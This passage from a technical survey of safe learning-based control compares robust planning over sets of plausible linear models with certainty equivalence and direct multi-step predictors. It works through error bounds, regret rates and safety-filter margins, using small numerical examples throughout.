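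Other recent work leaves the question of hardware open. *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals* (2025) plans with fewer state variables to make large systems manageable, and lists experiments on soft robots as future work. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) reports no collisions in 100 simulated parking tasks with a filter that does not use a tube. But the filter planned with the same equations used to simulate the car, so there was no model error to correct.

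### Choosing the feedback for an unknown system

A tube with a fixed $K$ requires feedback that stabilizes the real system. The agent can often find such feedback with a rough model, before it has learned an accurate one. In the scalar example, $K = -0.6$ stabilizes the system for any coefficient between $-0.4$ and 1.6. Wabersich and Zeilinger calculated $K$ for the spring from the model with 20% errors. The spectral radius of $A + BK$ is 0.90 for that model and 0.88 for the real system, so the feedback works about equally well for both. As the model error grows, the tube usually becomes wide well before the feedback fails to stabilize the system.

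But there may be no single $K$ that stabilizes the system if the effect of the actions is uncertain. Suppose we don't know whether an action of 1 pushes the scalar system up or down. With a coefficient of 1.1, stabilizing it takes a negative $K$ in one case and a positive $K$ in the other, so no value works for both. System level synthesis does not solve this, because its equations also contain $B$. Someone has to find out the direction first, from physics or a cautious experiment, and a tube-based filter cannot make that experiment safe.

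## The case for planning against every model the data allow

A filter that uses a tube first needs feedback that works on the real system, and finding that feedback takes data. The data contain noise, so many pairs of matrices $A$ and $B$ could have produced them. Some researchers therefore keep a set of plausible pairs and accept an action only if it is safe for every pair in the set. They can use the same rule to decide which experiments are safe enough to run.

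A wrong coefficient is less dangerous than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size, because the true coefficient does not change from step to step. If the coefficient of a scalar system lies between 1.05 and 1.15, a disturbance bound has to allow for 1.15 at one step and 1.05 at the next. A method that plans for a set of models can in principle rule out such changes.

### How far the fitted matrices can be from the true ones

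The error bound of Dean and colleagues applies to a simple kind of experiment. An engineer starts the system at zero, applies random actions for a fixed number of steps, keeps the last transition, and repeats this $N$ times. The actions and the noise are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_w$ in every coordinate. If $N$ is at least $8(n+m) + 16\log(4/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted matrix $\hat{B}$ satisfies

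$$\|\hat{B} - B\| \;\le\; 16\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2m)\log(36/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The bound for $A$ is the same, except that $\sigma_u$ is replaced by the standard deviation of the final state in the direction where that state varies least.

The bound depends on the system's dimension through $n + 2m$, which is 4 for the pendulum and 382 for SafeHumanoid. At the same noise level, SafeHumanoid would need about 95 times as many experiments for the same bound on $B$. The engineer also has to vary the actions to learn $B$, whereas noise alone moves the state enough to estimate $A$. Unstable systems tend to be hard to control but easy to estimate, because they amplify every push instead of damping it.

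The constants in the formula are too large for practical use. Dean and colleagues' test system has three states and three actions, with $\sigma_u = \sigma_w = 1$ and $B$ equal to the identity matrix. At 95% confidence, the bound on the error in $B$ is about $123/\sqrt{N}$, which falls to 0.1 only after 1.5 million experiments. They therefore use the bootstrap in their simulations. They generate new data from the fitted model with fresh noise, refit the model, and record how far the new coefficients are from the old ones. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the distances as the error bound. With enough data, this estimate was about twice the true error.

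A single number for each matrix also hides where the model is accurate. Let $z$ be a state and action stacked into one vector, and let $M$ be the sum of $zz^\top$ over $N$ independent recorded transitions. Another of Dean and colleagues' results implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, wrong coefficients change the prediction at any $z$ by at most

$$\sigma_w\left(\sqrt{n+m} + \sqrt{n} + \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}.$$

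The last factor is small when $z$ points in a direction that the data cover well, and it grows with the size of $z$, as any error from wrong coefficients does.

### One controller for the whole set

Dean and colleagues use these bounds in a method they call coarse identification. The engineer fits a model, bounds its error, and designs a controller that stabilizes every model within the bound. They apply the method to the linear quadratic regulator problem, where the goal is to keep the state near zero with little effort by minimizing the average of $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$ for given weights $Q$ and $R$. The problem has no limits on the state or action.

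Take the estimated system $x' = 1.1x + u + w$ with feedback $u = -0.6x$, which multiplies the state by 0.5 at each step. If each of the two coefficients could be wrong by 0.05, the true multiplier differs from 0.5 by at most $0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.08$. It therefore stays below 1 for every model in the set. Dean and colleagues' stability condition is $\gamma < 1$, where for a system with one state and one action

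$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B|K|}{1 - |\hat{a} + \hat{b}K|} = \frac{0.08}{0.5} = 0.16.$$

The numerator is the largest change in the multiplier, and the denominator is the multiplier's distance from 1. In a system with more states, the reciprocal of the denominator becomes the largest factor by which the feedback loop amplifies a persistent disturbance.

The same $\gamma$ limits the loss of performance. If $J$ is the square root of the average cost, its true value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the value calculated from the estimated model. Here the bound allows $J$ to increase by 19%, although the worst model in the set increases it by only 6%. Finding the best controller for the worst model in the set is intractable in general, so Dean and colleagues minimize the upper bound instead. They use system level synthesis, which gives a convex problem for each fixed $\gamma$.

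The resulting controller has a guarantee relative to the best controller for the true system, whose feedback matrix is $K_\star$ and whose loop amplifies disturbances by at most $R_\star$:

$$\frac{J - J_\star}{J_\star} \;\le\; 5\,(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B\|K_\star\|)\,R_\star,$$

provided that the right-hand side is at most 1. If $-0.6$ is the best feedback in the example, the guarantee is an excess of at most 80%. This limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the model improves. The full guarantee from data to controller assumes that the system is exactly linear, that the noise is independent and normally distributed, and that the engineer can measure the whole state and reset the system. The number of experiments it requires depends on properties of the unknown system, so nobody can calculate it exactly in advance.

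In the simulations, a controller designed as though the estimate were exact stabilized the system in only about 80 of 100 trials, even after 60 experiments of six steps each. When it succeeded, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. But an engineer would have no warning of the failures, whereas the robust design problem gives a warning by having no solution when the uncertainty is too large.

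Dean and colleagues required stability for every model in the set but minimized the objective for the estimated model alone. The resulting controllers performed nearly ten times better than those that minimized the upper bound. A safety filter and its agent divide the work in a similar way, with the filter enforcing safety and the agent pursuing reward.

The method also doesn't use the fact that the system's coefficients are constant. Dean and colleagues point out that their proof uses only the size of the model error, so it would hold even if the error changed from step to step. They expect that taking the constant error into account could make the controllers considerably less cautious.

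### Adding limits on states and actions

*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) starts from a rough model with error bounds. It adds linear constraints that must hold for every model within those bounds and for every disturbance within its own bound.

A fixed tube has to allow for the model error at the edge of the safe set, but their margin does not. In the scalar example, with a coefficient between 1.05 and 1.15 and noise of at most 0.02, the fixed tube extended 0.14 to each side. If the system starts at zero, their margin is 0.044. With limits ten times as wide, the fixed tube would extend 1.04 to each side, while their margin would remain 0.044.

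The comparison reverses when the state starts far from zero. From a state of 1, the part of the margin that covers model error grows to 0.22 and stays there, even as the state returns to zero. Dean and colleagues therefore first use a separate controller to bring large initial states closer to zero.

To collect data, the method adds a bounded random number to each action of the safe controller and treats its effect as extra noise. In the scalar example, random additions of up to 0.05 increase the largest possible deviation from 0.044 to 0.156. The system never has to be reset, and the error bound still shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

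The test used a simulated system with two states between $-8$ and 8 and actions between $-4$ and 4. The initial coefficient errors were up to 0.1, and the controller allowed for random additions of up to 0.5 to its actions. As the model improved, the controller could accommodate either larger random additions or tighter limits.

The performance guarantee includes an extra term for the performance lost by keeping a margin from the limits. This term is zero if the best controller stays well away from the limits and the model error is small enough, but any model error makes it positive if the best controller reaches a limit. In the simulated system, the term was almost zero for coefficient errors up to 0.03. At 0.05, the problem with tightened limits, on which the guarantee depends, had no solution.

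### Growing a region of safe actions

An engineer may know one safe action without having even a rough model. In Google's data centers, for example, very high fan speeds and water flow keep the air cool, but at considerable expense. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) studied this cooling problem in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*. They start from a known safe action and look for a distance $r$ such that the agent can freely choose any action within $r$ of it.

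For one step, the check has a simple formula. Let $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$ be the fitted coefficients for one temperature, and suppose the distance between the full fitted and true coefficient matrices is at most $\varepsilon$. The highest expected temperature under any model in the set is

$$\hat{a}^\top x_0 + \hat{b}^\top u + \varepsilon\sqrt{\|x_0\|^2 + \|u\|^2},$$

because the worst coefficient error points in the same direction as the state and action. The formula printed in the paper multiplies the prediction by $\varepsilon$ as well, which appears to be a slip.

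Lu and colleagues require every sequence of actions from the ball to be safe over the whole trajectory under every model in the set, because checking only one step is not enough, for the same reason as with the braking car. Suppose a scalar system without noise multiplies its state by a coefficient between 0.85 and 0.95 at each step and adds the action. The state has an upper limit of 1, and the safe action is 0. Starting from zero, actions of up to $r$ can eventually push the state to $r/(1-0.95) = 20r$, so $r$ can be at most 0.05. If more data narrow the coefficient's range to between 0.88 and 0.92, $r$ can rise to 0.08.

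Inside the ball the agent can apply random actions without checking them one by one. But the ball has to be small enough that every possible sequence of actions is safe, including one that pushes the state towards the limit at every step. A filter that measures the state could allow much larger actions when the state is far from the limit. The method also requires a system that is stable without feedback, so it could not handle an upright pendulum.

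Checking a ball exactly is difficult because the worst case depends on high powers of the unknown matrix $A$. The problem is not convex, so a solver could miss the worst case and approve an unsafe ball. Lu and colleagues report that in a simplified model of data center cooling, properly calculated safe regions made exploration more efficient. With random noise, their guarantee applies to each trajectory separately, so the risk accumulates over repeated runs.

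### Safety over T steps under every consistent model

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, ask when safety can be checked exactly. In their basic problem, the system follows $x' = Ax$ without actions or noise, and the experimenter chooses only the starting state. The matrix $A$ belongs to a known initial set, and every observed trajectory rules out the matrices that do not reproduce it. A starting state is safe if the system stays within the limits for $T$ steps under every remaining matrix.

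For a scalar system whose coefficient is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.3 and whose state must not exceed 1, a positive starting state is safe for one step if it is at most $1/1.3 = 0.77$ and for two steps if it is at most $1/1.3^2 = 0.59$. The system has no noise, so one measurement then gives the coefficient exactly. If the coefficient is 1.1, the one-step limit rises to 0.91.

With more states, the case $T = 1$ remains easy because the next state is linear in $A$. If the initial set is a polyhedron, the worst matrix is at one of its corners, but there may be far too many corners to check individually. Suppose the set consists of all matrices whose entries satisfy $\langle V_j, A\rangle \le v_j$, where $\langle V, A\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Linear programming duality then turns the condition $g^\top Ax \le h_i$ for every such $A$ into the search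 for numbers $\mu_j \ge 0$ with

$$\sum_j \mu_j V_j = g\,x^\top \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \mu_j v_j \le h_i.$$

Both conditions are linear in $x$ and $\mu$, so a linear program can find the safe starting state with the lowest objective value. Ahmadi and colleagues use such programs to learn the system from at most $n$ safe trajectories or to prove that safe learning is impossible.

For $T = 2$, the state contains $A^2$, and checking corners no longer works. Consider the two matrices

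$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 6 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

and suppose that the true matrix could be either of them or any weighted average. Start at $(0.15, 0.15)$ with an upper limit of 1 on each coordinate. Under either matrix, one coordinate reaches 0.9 after one step, and both are zero after two. Under the average of the two matrices, both coordinates are 0.45 after one step but 1.35 after two. The most dangerous model lies between two models that are both safe.

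When the initial set is an ellipsoid, Ahmadi and colleagues solve the two-step problem exactly. They use semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. For an unlimited number of steps, they can calculate only part of the safe set.

| Steps | Initial set of matrices | Calculation | Trajectories that suffice |
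|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | Polyhedron | Exact, linear programming | At most $n$ |
| $T = 2$ | Ellipsoid | Exact, semidefinite programming | About $n/2$ |
| $T = \infty$ | Closed, bounded set of stable matrices | Part of the safe set, semidefinite programming | 1 |

The numbers for $T = 2$ and $T = \infty$ hold except in special cases. Longer trajectories require fewer experiments because each step supplies $n$ equations for the $n^2$ unknown entries, but fewer starting states are safe for a longer trajectory.

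These results show how quickly exact planning becomes difficult, but they do not provide a multi-step filter for a learning agent. Ahmadi and colleagues extend the one-step case to actions, bounded noise and some nonlinear systems. A filter that looks five steps ahead must use approximations such as those of Dean and colleagues. These are convex for a given starting state but can reject safe actions.

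### Using the estimate as if it were exact

Certainty equivalence is the simpler alternative. The engineer fits a model and designs the best controller for it, ignoring the model's error. This made the system unstable in some trials, all of them based on short, noisy experiments. When the model error is small, the approach is hard to beat on average cost.

In the scalar system with a true coefficient of 1.1 and equal weights on the state and the action, the best feedback is about $-0.70$. An engineer who estimates the coefficient as 1.2 chooses $-0.79$, which increases the average cost by 1.4%. With an estimate of 1.15, the increase is 0.35%, so halving the error divides the excess cost by about four. This happens because the cost has zero slope at the best feedback, so a small mistake in the feedback has only a second-order effect. The general coarse-identification bound on excess cost shrinks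 only in proportion to the error.

This matters for regret, the total cost of a learning controller minus the expected cost of a comparison controller designed with full knowledge of the system. According to *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025), Mania and colleagues (2019), Simchowitz and Foster (2020) and others showed that, in problems without constraints, certainty equivalence achieves the best possible long-run rate of regret. That rate is $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is now the total number of steps.

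A small model error can break a hard limit even when it barely raises the average cost. Suppose the scalar system is at 0.9 and the controller chooses an action that should bring it exactly to the limit of 1. If the estimated coefficient is 1.05 and the true one is 1.1, the state reaches 1.045. Halving the coefficient error halves the overshoot, but the state still crosses the limit. If the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the controller breaks the limit half the time, however small the error. A low average cost therefore doesn't justify leaving out the safety margin.

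### The price of learning under constraints

The margin also changes how quickly regret grows. A car that stays 0.01 below a speed limit of 1 loses 1% of its speed, and halving the margin halves the loss. With constraints, the loss in performance is proportional to the model error, whereas without them it is proportional to the square of the error.

As a rough calculation, suppose a controller explores for $T_0$ of its $T$ steps at a cost of 1 per step, which leaves a model error of $1/\sqrt{T_0}$, and then uses the fitted model for the rest. If the excess cost per step is the square of the error, the total is about $T_0 + T/T_0$, which is smallest at $T_0 = \sqrt{T}$. If the excess cost equals the error, the total is about $T_0 + T/\sqrt{T_0}$, and its minimum grows as $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, the minimum totals are about 2,000 and 19,000.

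Early results for constrained systems had the slower rate. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) presents a method that updates the controller during operation and keeps the system within its limits throughout, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. It assumes bounded noise and measures regret against the best linear controller that is always safe. Schiffer and Janson point out that this can be a weak standard. A linear controller reacts equally strongly in both directions, even if one limit is much closer than the other.

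A controller that keeps learning without adding to its control cost can avoid the slower rate. If its error after $t$ steps is about $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the excess cost is proportional to the error, the errors sum to about $2\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps and the total excess cost grows at the same rate. Schiffer and Janson prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for systems with one state and one action. They compare their algorithm with the best truncated linear controller, which is in effect a linear controller with a one-step safety filter. It applies linear feedback unless the expected next state would cross a limit, in which case it chooses the action that brings the expected state exactly to the limit.

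Schiffer and Janson show that this truncation speeds up learning when the limits affect the best controller. This is probably because fixed linear feedback keeps the action strictly proportional to the state, so the data cannot separate their effects. Corrections near the limits break this proportion, so a safety filter can supply some of the variation that the fit requires.

The guarantee applies to the expected next state. If the noise is bounded, an engineer can convert the guarantee into a strict limit on the real state by moving the limit inwards. If the noise is normally distributed and the controller places the expected state at the limit, the real state will cross it about half the time, so the engineer has to set the controller's limit well inside the real one.

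*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) extends the $\sqrt{T}$ regret rate to systems with many states and actions. The noise can be normally distributed, and each limit must hold with a stated probability at every step. For example, if a normally distributed quantity has a mean of zero and must stay below 1 with 98% probability, its standard deviation can be at most 0.49. Each limit therefore caps a variance, which is a linear condition on the covariance matrix of the states and actions. The algorithm chooses this matrix directly.

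The algorithm by Hutchinson and colleagues first finds the plan with the lowest cost under favorable assumptions about the unknown coefficients. It then mixes this plan with a known safe one until the result satisfies the limits under unfavorable assumptions. The favorable plan encourages exploration, and the mixture moves closer to it as the uncertainty shrinks. The algorithm also changes the controller slowly, because a sudden change could make the covariance differ from the planned one for several steps.

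The algorithm needs an initial controller that stabilizes the system and satisfies the limits with a margin. It also needs the noise covariance and a bound on the size of $A$ and $B$. These assumptions may be reasonable for a car or robot that already has a cautious controller, but the regret guarantee covers only exactly linear systems with quadratic costs.

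## The case for predicting each future step directly

Planning for every plausible model becomes hard after one or two steps because the prediction contains powers of the unknown matrix $A$, which also make errors compound. Both problems come from feeding the model's output back in as its next input. Some researchers avoid this by fitting a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead, up to the horizon. A prediction 20 steps ahead is then a single calculation from the current measurement and the planned actions, so errors in earlier predictions don't affect it.

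### Three ways to fit a predictor

Let $y_t$ be what the sensors measure at time $t$, which may be the whole state or only part of it. The usual approach, leaving out the offset, is to fit a one-step model

$$\min_{A,B}\;\sum_t \|y_{t+1} - Ay_t - Bu_t\|^2$$

and roll it forward:

$$\hat{y}_{t+k} = A^k y_t + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^{\,k-1-i}B\,u_{t+i}.$$

An engineer can also keep this form but choose $A$ and $B$ so that the rolled-forward predictions are accurate over the whole horizon. The quantity to minimize is then a multi-step loss:

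$$\min_{A,B}\;\sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{H} \|y_{t+k} - \hat{y}_{t+k}\|^2.$$

This loss contains powers of $A$, so the fit no longer has a closed-form solution, and a search for the minimum can stop at a local optimum.

A direct multi-step predictor has separate matrices $P_k$ and $Q_k$ for every step $k$:

$$\min_{P_k,Q_k}\;\sum_t \|y_{t+k} - P_k y_t - Q_k \bar{u}_{t,k}\|^2,$$

where $\bar{u}_{t,k}$ stacks the $k$ actions from $u_t$ to $u_{t+k-1}$. This is ordinary least squares again, repeated $H$ times. If the system is exactly linear and the sensors measure the whole state, the correct $P_k$ is $A^k$, but nothing in the fit enforces that.

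A one-step model has $n^2 + nm$ coefficients, whichever loss the engineer uses. The direct predictor for step $k$ has $n^2 + knm$ coefficients, and the filter needs a separate predictor for every step.

| Predictor | Car, $H = 5$ | Car, $H = 20$ | SafeHumanoid, $H = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model, either loss | 6 | 6 | 127,020 |
| Direct predictors, all steps | 50 | 500 | 694,260 |

The extra data required is less than the totals suggest. Each entry of the predicted state has its own regression, which for SafeHumanoid has 365 unknowns when predicting one step ahead and 433 when predicting five. The minimum number of recorded segments therefore rises by less than a fifth. The filter's optimization also changes little, because the predictions are still linear in the planned actions.

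Direct prediction is older than the state-space approach in MPC. According to *State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control* (Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022), the first model predictive controllers came from the process industry and predicted outputs from a plant's measured response to its inputs. State-space models became standard later. In reinforcement learning, *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* introduced a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and returns the outcome, and reported better action choices than with a one-step model. *Learning Accurate Long term Dynamics for Model based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model of whole trajectories. Its input represents the plan with a few numbers instead of a list of actions, so the input does not grow with the horizon. This suits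 a planner better than a filter, which must check whatever action the agent proposes.

### When the sensors measure the whole state

In *Learning with Imperfect Models*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked when direct prediction is worth its extra coefficients. They analyzed the rolled-forward model and the direct predictor theoretically, but tested the multi-step loss only in simulation. The extended version, *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds theory for the multi-step loss and for control.

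Somalwar and colleagues consider a stable linear system with normally distributed noise and sensors that measure the whole state without error. They prove that, in the limit of large datasets, the rolled-forward model has the lowest prediction error, the direct predictor has the highest, and the model trained with the multi-step loss falls in between. For all three, the error from wrong coefficients shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, so these errors differ only by a constant factor.

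A system with one state and no actions, $x' = ax + w$, shows where the difference comes from. If the noise has a variance of 1, the fitted coefficient has a variance of about $(1-a^2)/N$. A small error in $a$ changes $a^k$ by $ka^{k-1}$ times as much, and the state itself has a variance of $1/(1-a^2)$. Wrong coefficients therefore add

$$\frac{k^2 a^{2(k-1)}}{N}$$

to the squared error at step $k$. For $a = 0.5$ and $k = 5$ this is $0.1/N$, because the model implies that the state will have almost vanished by then. The direct predictor has to learn this from data in which five steps of noise have accumulated. By the formulas of Somalwar and colleagues, it adds $2.2/N$, over twenty times as much.

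At $a = 0.9$ the figures are $10.8/N$ and $14.3/N$, and at $a = 1$ they would be equal. In systems with several states, the figures can still differ if only some eigenvalues approach 1.

The multi-step loss ranks second because it fits the correct form of model, but to noisier targets. With normally distributed noise, one-step least squares already extracts as much information from a large dataset as any method can.

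These differences may be too small to matter. With 300 recorded steps and $a = 0.9$, errors in the estimated coefficients add 1.0% to the rolled-forward model's squared error five steps ahead and 1.4% to the direct predictor's. The rest of the squared error comes from unavoidable noise. The direct predictor's disadvantage grows with the number of actions and the length of the horizon, so it would be larger for a robot with 17 motors.

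### When part of the state is hidden

The ordering reverses if the sensors measure only part of the state, or measure it with noise, and the model treats the latest measurement as the whole state. More data then no longer removes all of the avoidable error. Somalwar and colleagues find that the direct predictor has the least remaining error, the rolled-forward model has the most, and the model trained with a multi-step loss is again in between.

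With unlimited data, the direct predictor minimizes the multi-step error over all matrices. Training a one-step model on the multi-step loss minimizes the same error over only the matrices that such a model can produce, so the resulting error cannot be lower. Rolling forward a model fitted to minimize one-step error also gives a matrix in this smaller set, so its multi-step error cannot be lower than that of the model trained on the multi-step loss.

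Their example uses the coupled matrix whose two eigenvalues are both 0.9:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Noise with a variance of 1 acts on each coordinate, and the sensor measures only the first coordinate, adding its own noise of variance 1. In the long run, the measurement has a variance of 270.2, and successive measurements have a covariance of 267.2. The one-step fit returns their ratio, 0.99. The printed formula would give 0.97 because it omits a term. The influence of the past decays at a rate of 0.9 per step in the system, but at 0.99 in the fitted model.

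The hidden coordinate explains the discrepancy. When the measurement is high, the hidden coordinate has usually been positive for some time and will push the first coordinate up again on the next step. This push almost offsets the decay, so the best one-step coefficient is 0.99. Rolling the model forward applies that coefficient at every step, as if the push stayed equally strong, but the real push fades. A direct predictor for step 20 avoids this error because the engineer fits it to what happened 20 steps later.

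The table gives the mean squared error with unlimited data. For the multi-step loss, the horizon is 20 and the best single coefficient is about 0.96.

| Steps ahead | Rolled-forward model | Multi-step loss | Direct predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 55.7 |
| 10 | 146 | 136 | 136 |
| 20 | 283 | 235 | 233 |

At 20 steps, the rolled-forward model is worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 270. At five steps, the longest horizon in RAMPS, the rolled-forward model is only 1.5% worse than the direct predictor. In this example, direct prediction would therefore improve a short-horizon filter very little.

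The multi-step loss captures nearly all of the benefit at 20 steps with a single coefficient, but it is slightly less accurate than the ordinary fit at one and five steps because the larger errors at distant steps dominate the sum. An engineer can give the early steps more weight. In *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) examine how such weights affect a learned model's accuracy and the reward its agent earns. Multi-step training is still used for neural models. Li and colleagues use it because a one-step loss only indirectly controls the long predictions their planner relies on.

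Somalwar and colleagues also checked both orderings in simulation, using two-state systems with a horizon of 5, up to 3,000 recorded steps and 2,500 datasets. The average errors converged to the predicted values.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to one-step models, since an engineer who suspects a hidden variable can include earlier measurements in the model's input. Two successive positions of a car, for example, give its approximate velocity. In the example above, a correct model that made the best use of all past measurements would have an error of 43 at five steps, compared with 55.7 for the direct predictor. At 20 steps, the errors would be 224 and 233. Adding past measurements can therefore help more than switching to direct prediction, especially at short horizons, though a direct predictor can use past measurements too.

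The theory also covers only one kind of wrong model, in which a linear system has unmeasured variables or noisy sensors. It says nothing directly about air drag or other missing nonlinearity. Somalwar and colleagues tested one nonlinear system, which has two variables:

$$p' = 0.9p + \text{noise}, \qquad q' = 0.9\,(q - p^2) + \text{noise}.$$

With 200 datasets of 300 steps and horizons from 5 to 25, both orderings appeared again. The rolled-forward model did best when the predictors received $p$, $q$, $p^2$ and a constant, and the direct predictor did best when they received only a noisy measurement of $q$. But adding $p^2$ to the state makes this system linear apart from the noise. This is about as close to the linear theory as a nonlinear system can be, so the result is weak evidence about drag or contact forces.

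### From prediction to control

More accurate predictions do not always produce a better controller, so Somalwar and colleagues also used the three predictors for control. At each step, their controller plans the next 20 actions to minimize the predicted sum of squared measurements and squared actions, then applies only the first.

When the sensors measure the whole state, the rolled-forward model's excess control cost provably shrinks at least as fast as that of the model trained with the multi-step loss, apart from a term that decreases exponentially with the horizon. A comparison with the direct predictor is left to future work. In a simulation with 2,500 datasets, the direct predictor led to better control than the multi-step loss despite making less accurate predictions, so more accurate prediction does not always mean better control.

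With a hidden state, all the evidence comes from simulation. The test system was

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} a & 1 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the controller again received only a noisy measurement of the first coordinate. With $a = 0.6$, both one-step models led to stable control given enough data, but the rolled-forward model failed with small datasets. With $a = 0.75$, only the direct predictor stabilized the system, judging by the average spectral radius over 2,500 datasets. This system is stable if nobody controls it at all, so the controllers based on the other two predictors turned a stable system into an unstable one.

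Somalwar and colleagues offer two plausible but unproven explanations. First, the direct predictor has less remaining error, so the resulting feedback is more likely to be close to feedback that works. Second, long-range errors depend mostly on the slowest-decaying part of the motion, so fitting several steps ahead improves accuracy in the part that matters most for stability.

The paper lists $B = 0$ for this system, which cannot be the matrix used in a control experiment, so checking the result requires the published code. The test is also narrow. The controller reacts only to the latest measurement, whereas engineers would normally estimate the hidden coordinate from past ones, and the test had no limits on states or actions. It shows that rolling a model forward can be dangerous when a variable is missing, but not how often this would happen to a safety filter.

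### An error bound for each step

For a safety filter, the size of the guaranteed margin matters more than the average error. RAMPS computes its worst-case margin by adding up one-step errors, as if each step contributed a new error of the largest possible size. A filter with direct predictors can instead base its margin on each predictor's measured error at the step it predicts.

When the sensors are noisy, compounding a one-step error bound can greatly overstate the error several steps ahead. Suppose a system follows $x' = 0.9x + u$ exactly, the model has the right coefficients, and the sensor can be off by 0.1. A prediction one step ahead is off by at most 0.09, and compounding this bound over 10 steps gives 0.59. But the sensor error enters the prediction only once, at the start, and then decays. The true worst case after 10 steps is $0.9^{10} \times 0.1 = 0.035$, about a seventeenth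 of the compounded bound.

Terzi, Fagiano and colleagues (2018), in *On multi-step prediction models for receding horizon control*, use data to calculate such bounds for each step $k$ in stable linear systems with bounded sensor error.

1. Find the smallest number $\lambda$ for which some set of coefficients matches every recorded outcome to within $\lambda$ plus the sensor error.
2. Multiply $\lambda$ by a safety factor, which was 1.2 in their test, because new data may contain larger errors than the recording.
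3. Keep every set of coefficients that matches the data to within the enlarged $\lambda$.
4. Choose the coefficients whose predictions differ least, in the worst case, from those of all the others. The largest difference, multiplied by another safety factor, plus the enlarged $\lambda$, is the error bound for step $k$.

Every calculation is a linear program. In a simulation with 500 measurements and a horizon of 10 steps, the bounds were far smaller than those from compounding a one-step model. They also decreased as the horizon grew, because the effect of the noisy starting measurements gradually faded and the planned inputs contained no noise. The bounds may not decrease in a system with continual outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind.

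The guarantee depends on the safety factors. Terzi and colleagues prove that, without them, the estimated $\lambda$ never exceeds the true one and approaches it from below as data accumulate. With finite data the estimate is therefore usually too small, and they have to assume that the factors make up the difference. An engineer can increase the factors after seeing a violation during operation, but by then a car may already have crossed a line.

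In *Robust multi-rate predictive control using multi-step prediction models learned from data* (Terzi, Farina and colleagues, 2021), the same team proves that the bound for the best direct predictor is never larger than the bound for any one-step model rolled forward to the same step. This is compatible with Somalwar and colleagues' finding that rolled-forward models are more accurate when the sensors measure the whole state, because that finding concerns average errors rather than guaranteed bounds. Terzi and colleagues calculate their bounds over all the $k$-step coefficients that the data allow, including combinations that no one-step model could produce. Their result follows almost by definition, since the best direct predictor is the one that minimizes this bound. A method that used the fact that all steps share one model could rule out some of those combinations and might reach a smaller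 bound.

The proof also suggests a compromise in which an engineer rolls a one-step model forward but calculates its error bound at each step from $k$-step data. The bound would be somewhat larger than the best direct predictor's, but it would avoid adding up one-step worst cases. In the noisy-sensor example, most of the reduction comes from measuring the error at the right step, and none comes from changing the predictor.

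### Margins when the coefficients are uncertain

Köhler and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether state-space models are "complicating safe data-driven designs". They answer no for cases where the engineer knows the model. Both kinds of predictor then give the same optimal plan, and a state-space model makes invariant sets easier to calculate and long-horizon problems faster to solve.

When the coefficients of a learned linear model are uncertain, the powers of $A$ in its multi-step predictions generally make the worst case intractable to compute. To predict two steps ahead, a direct predictor replaces $A^2$ with a separate unknown matrix $P_2$. The prediction is linear in $P_2$, so the worst case has a simple formula.

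For a limit $g^\top x_k \le h_i$ that must hold with a given probability, Köhler and colleagues require

$$g^\top(\hat{P}_k x_0 + \hat{Q}_k \bar{u}_k) \;+\; c\,s_k \;+\; r_k\left\|\Sigma_k^{1/2}\left(\begin{bmatrix} x_0 \\ \bar{u}_k \end{bmatrix} \otimes g\right)\right\| \;\le\; h_i.$$

The first term is the predicted value. In the second, $s_k$ bounds the spread caused by noise and by uncertainty about the starting state, and $c$ depends on the required probability. The third term is a margin for errors in the coefficients. $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of these errors, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the state and plan by every entry of $g$, so the margin grows with the size of the state and of the planned actions. Including this term makes the problem slightly harder to solve than a quadratic program, but it is still convex.

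The factor $r_k$ grows with the number of coefficients because the formula bounds all of them at once. For the car, at 95% confidence, it is 3.5 at step 1, 4.9 at step 5 and 7.8 at step 20. A wider margin is therefore one drawback of the extra coefficients.

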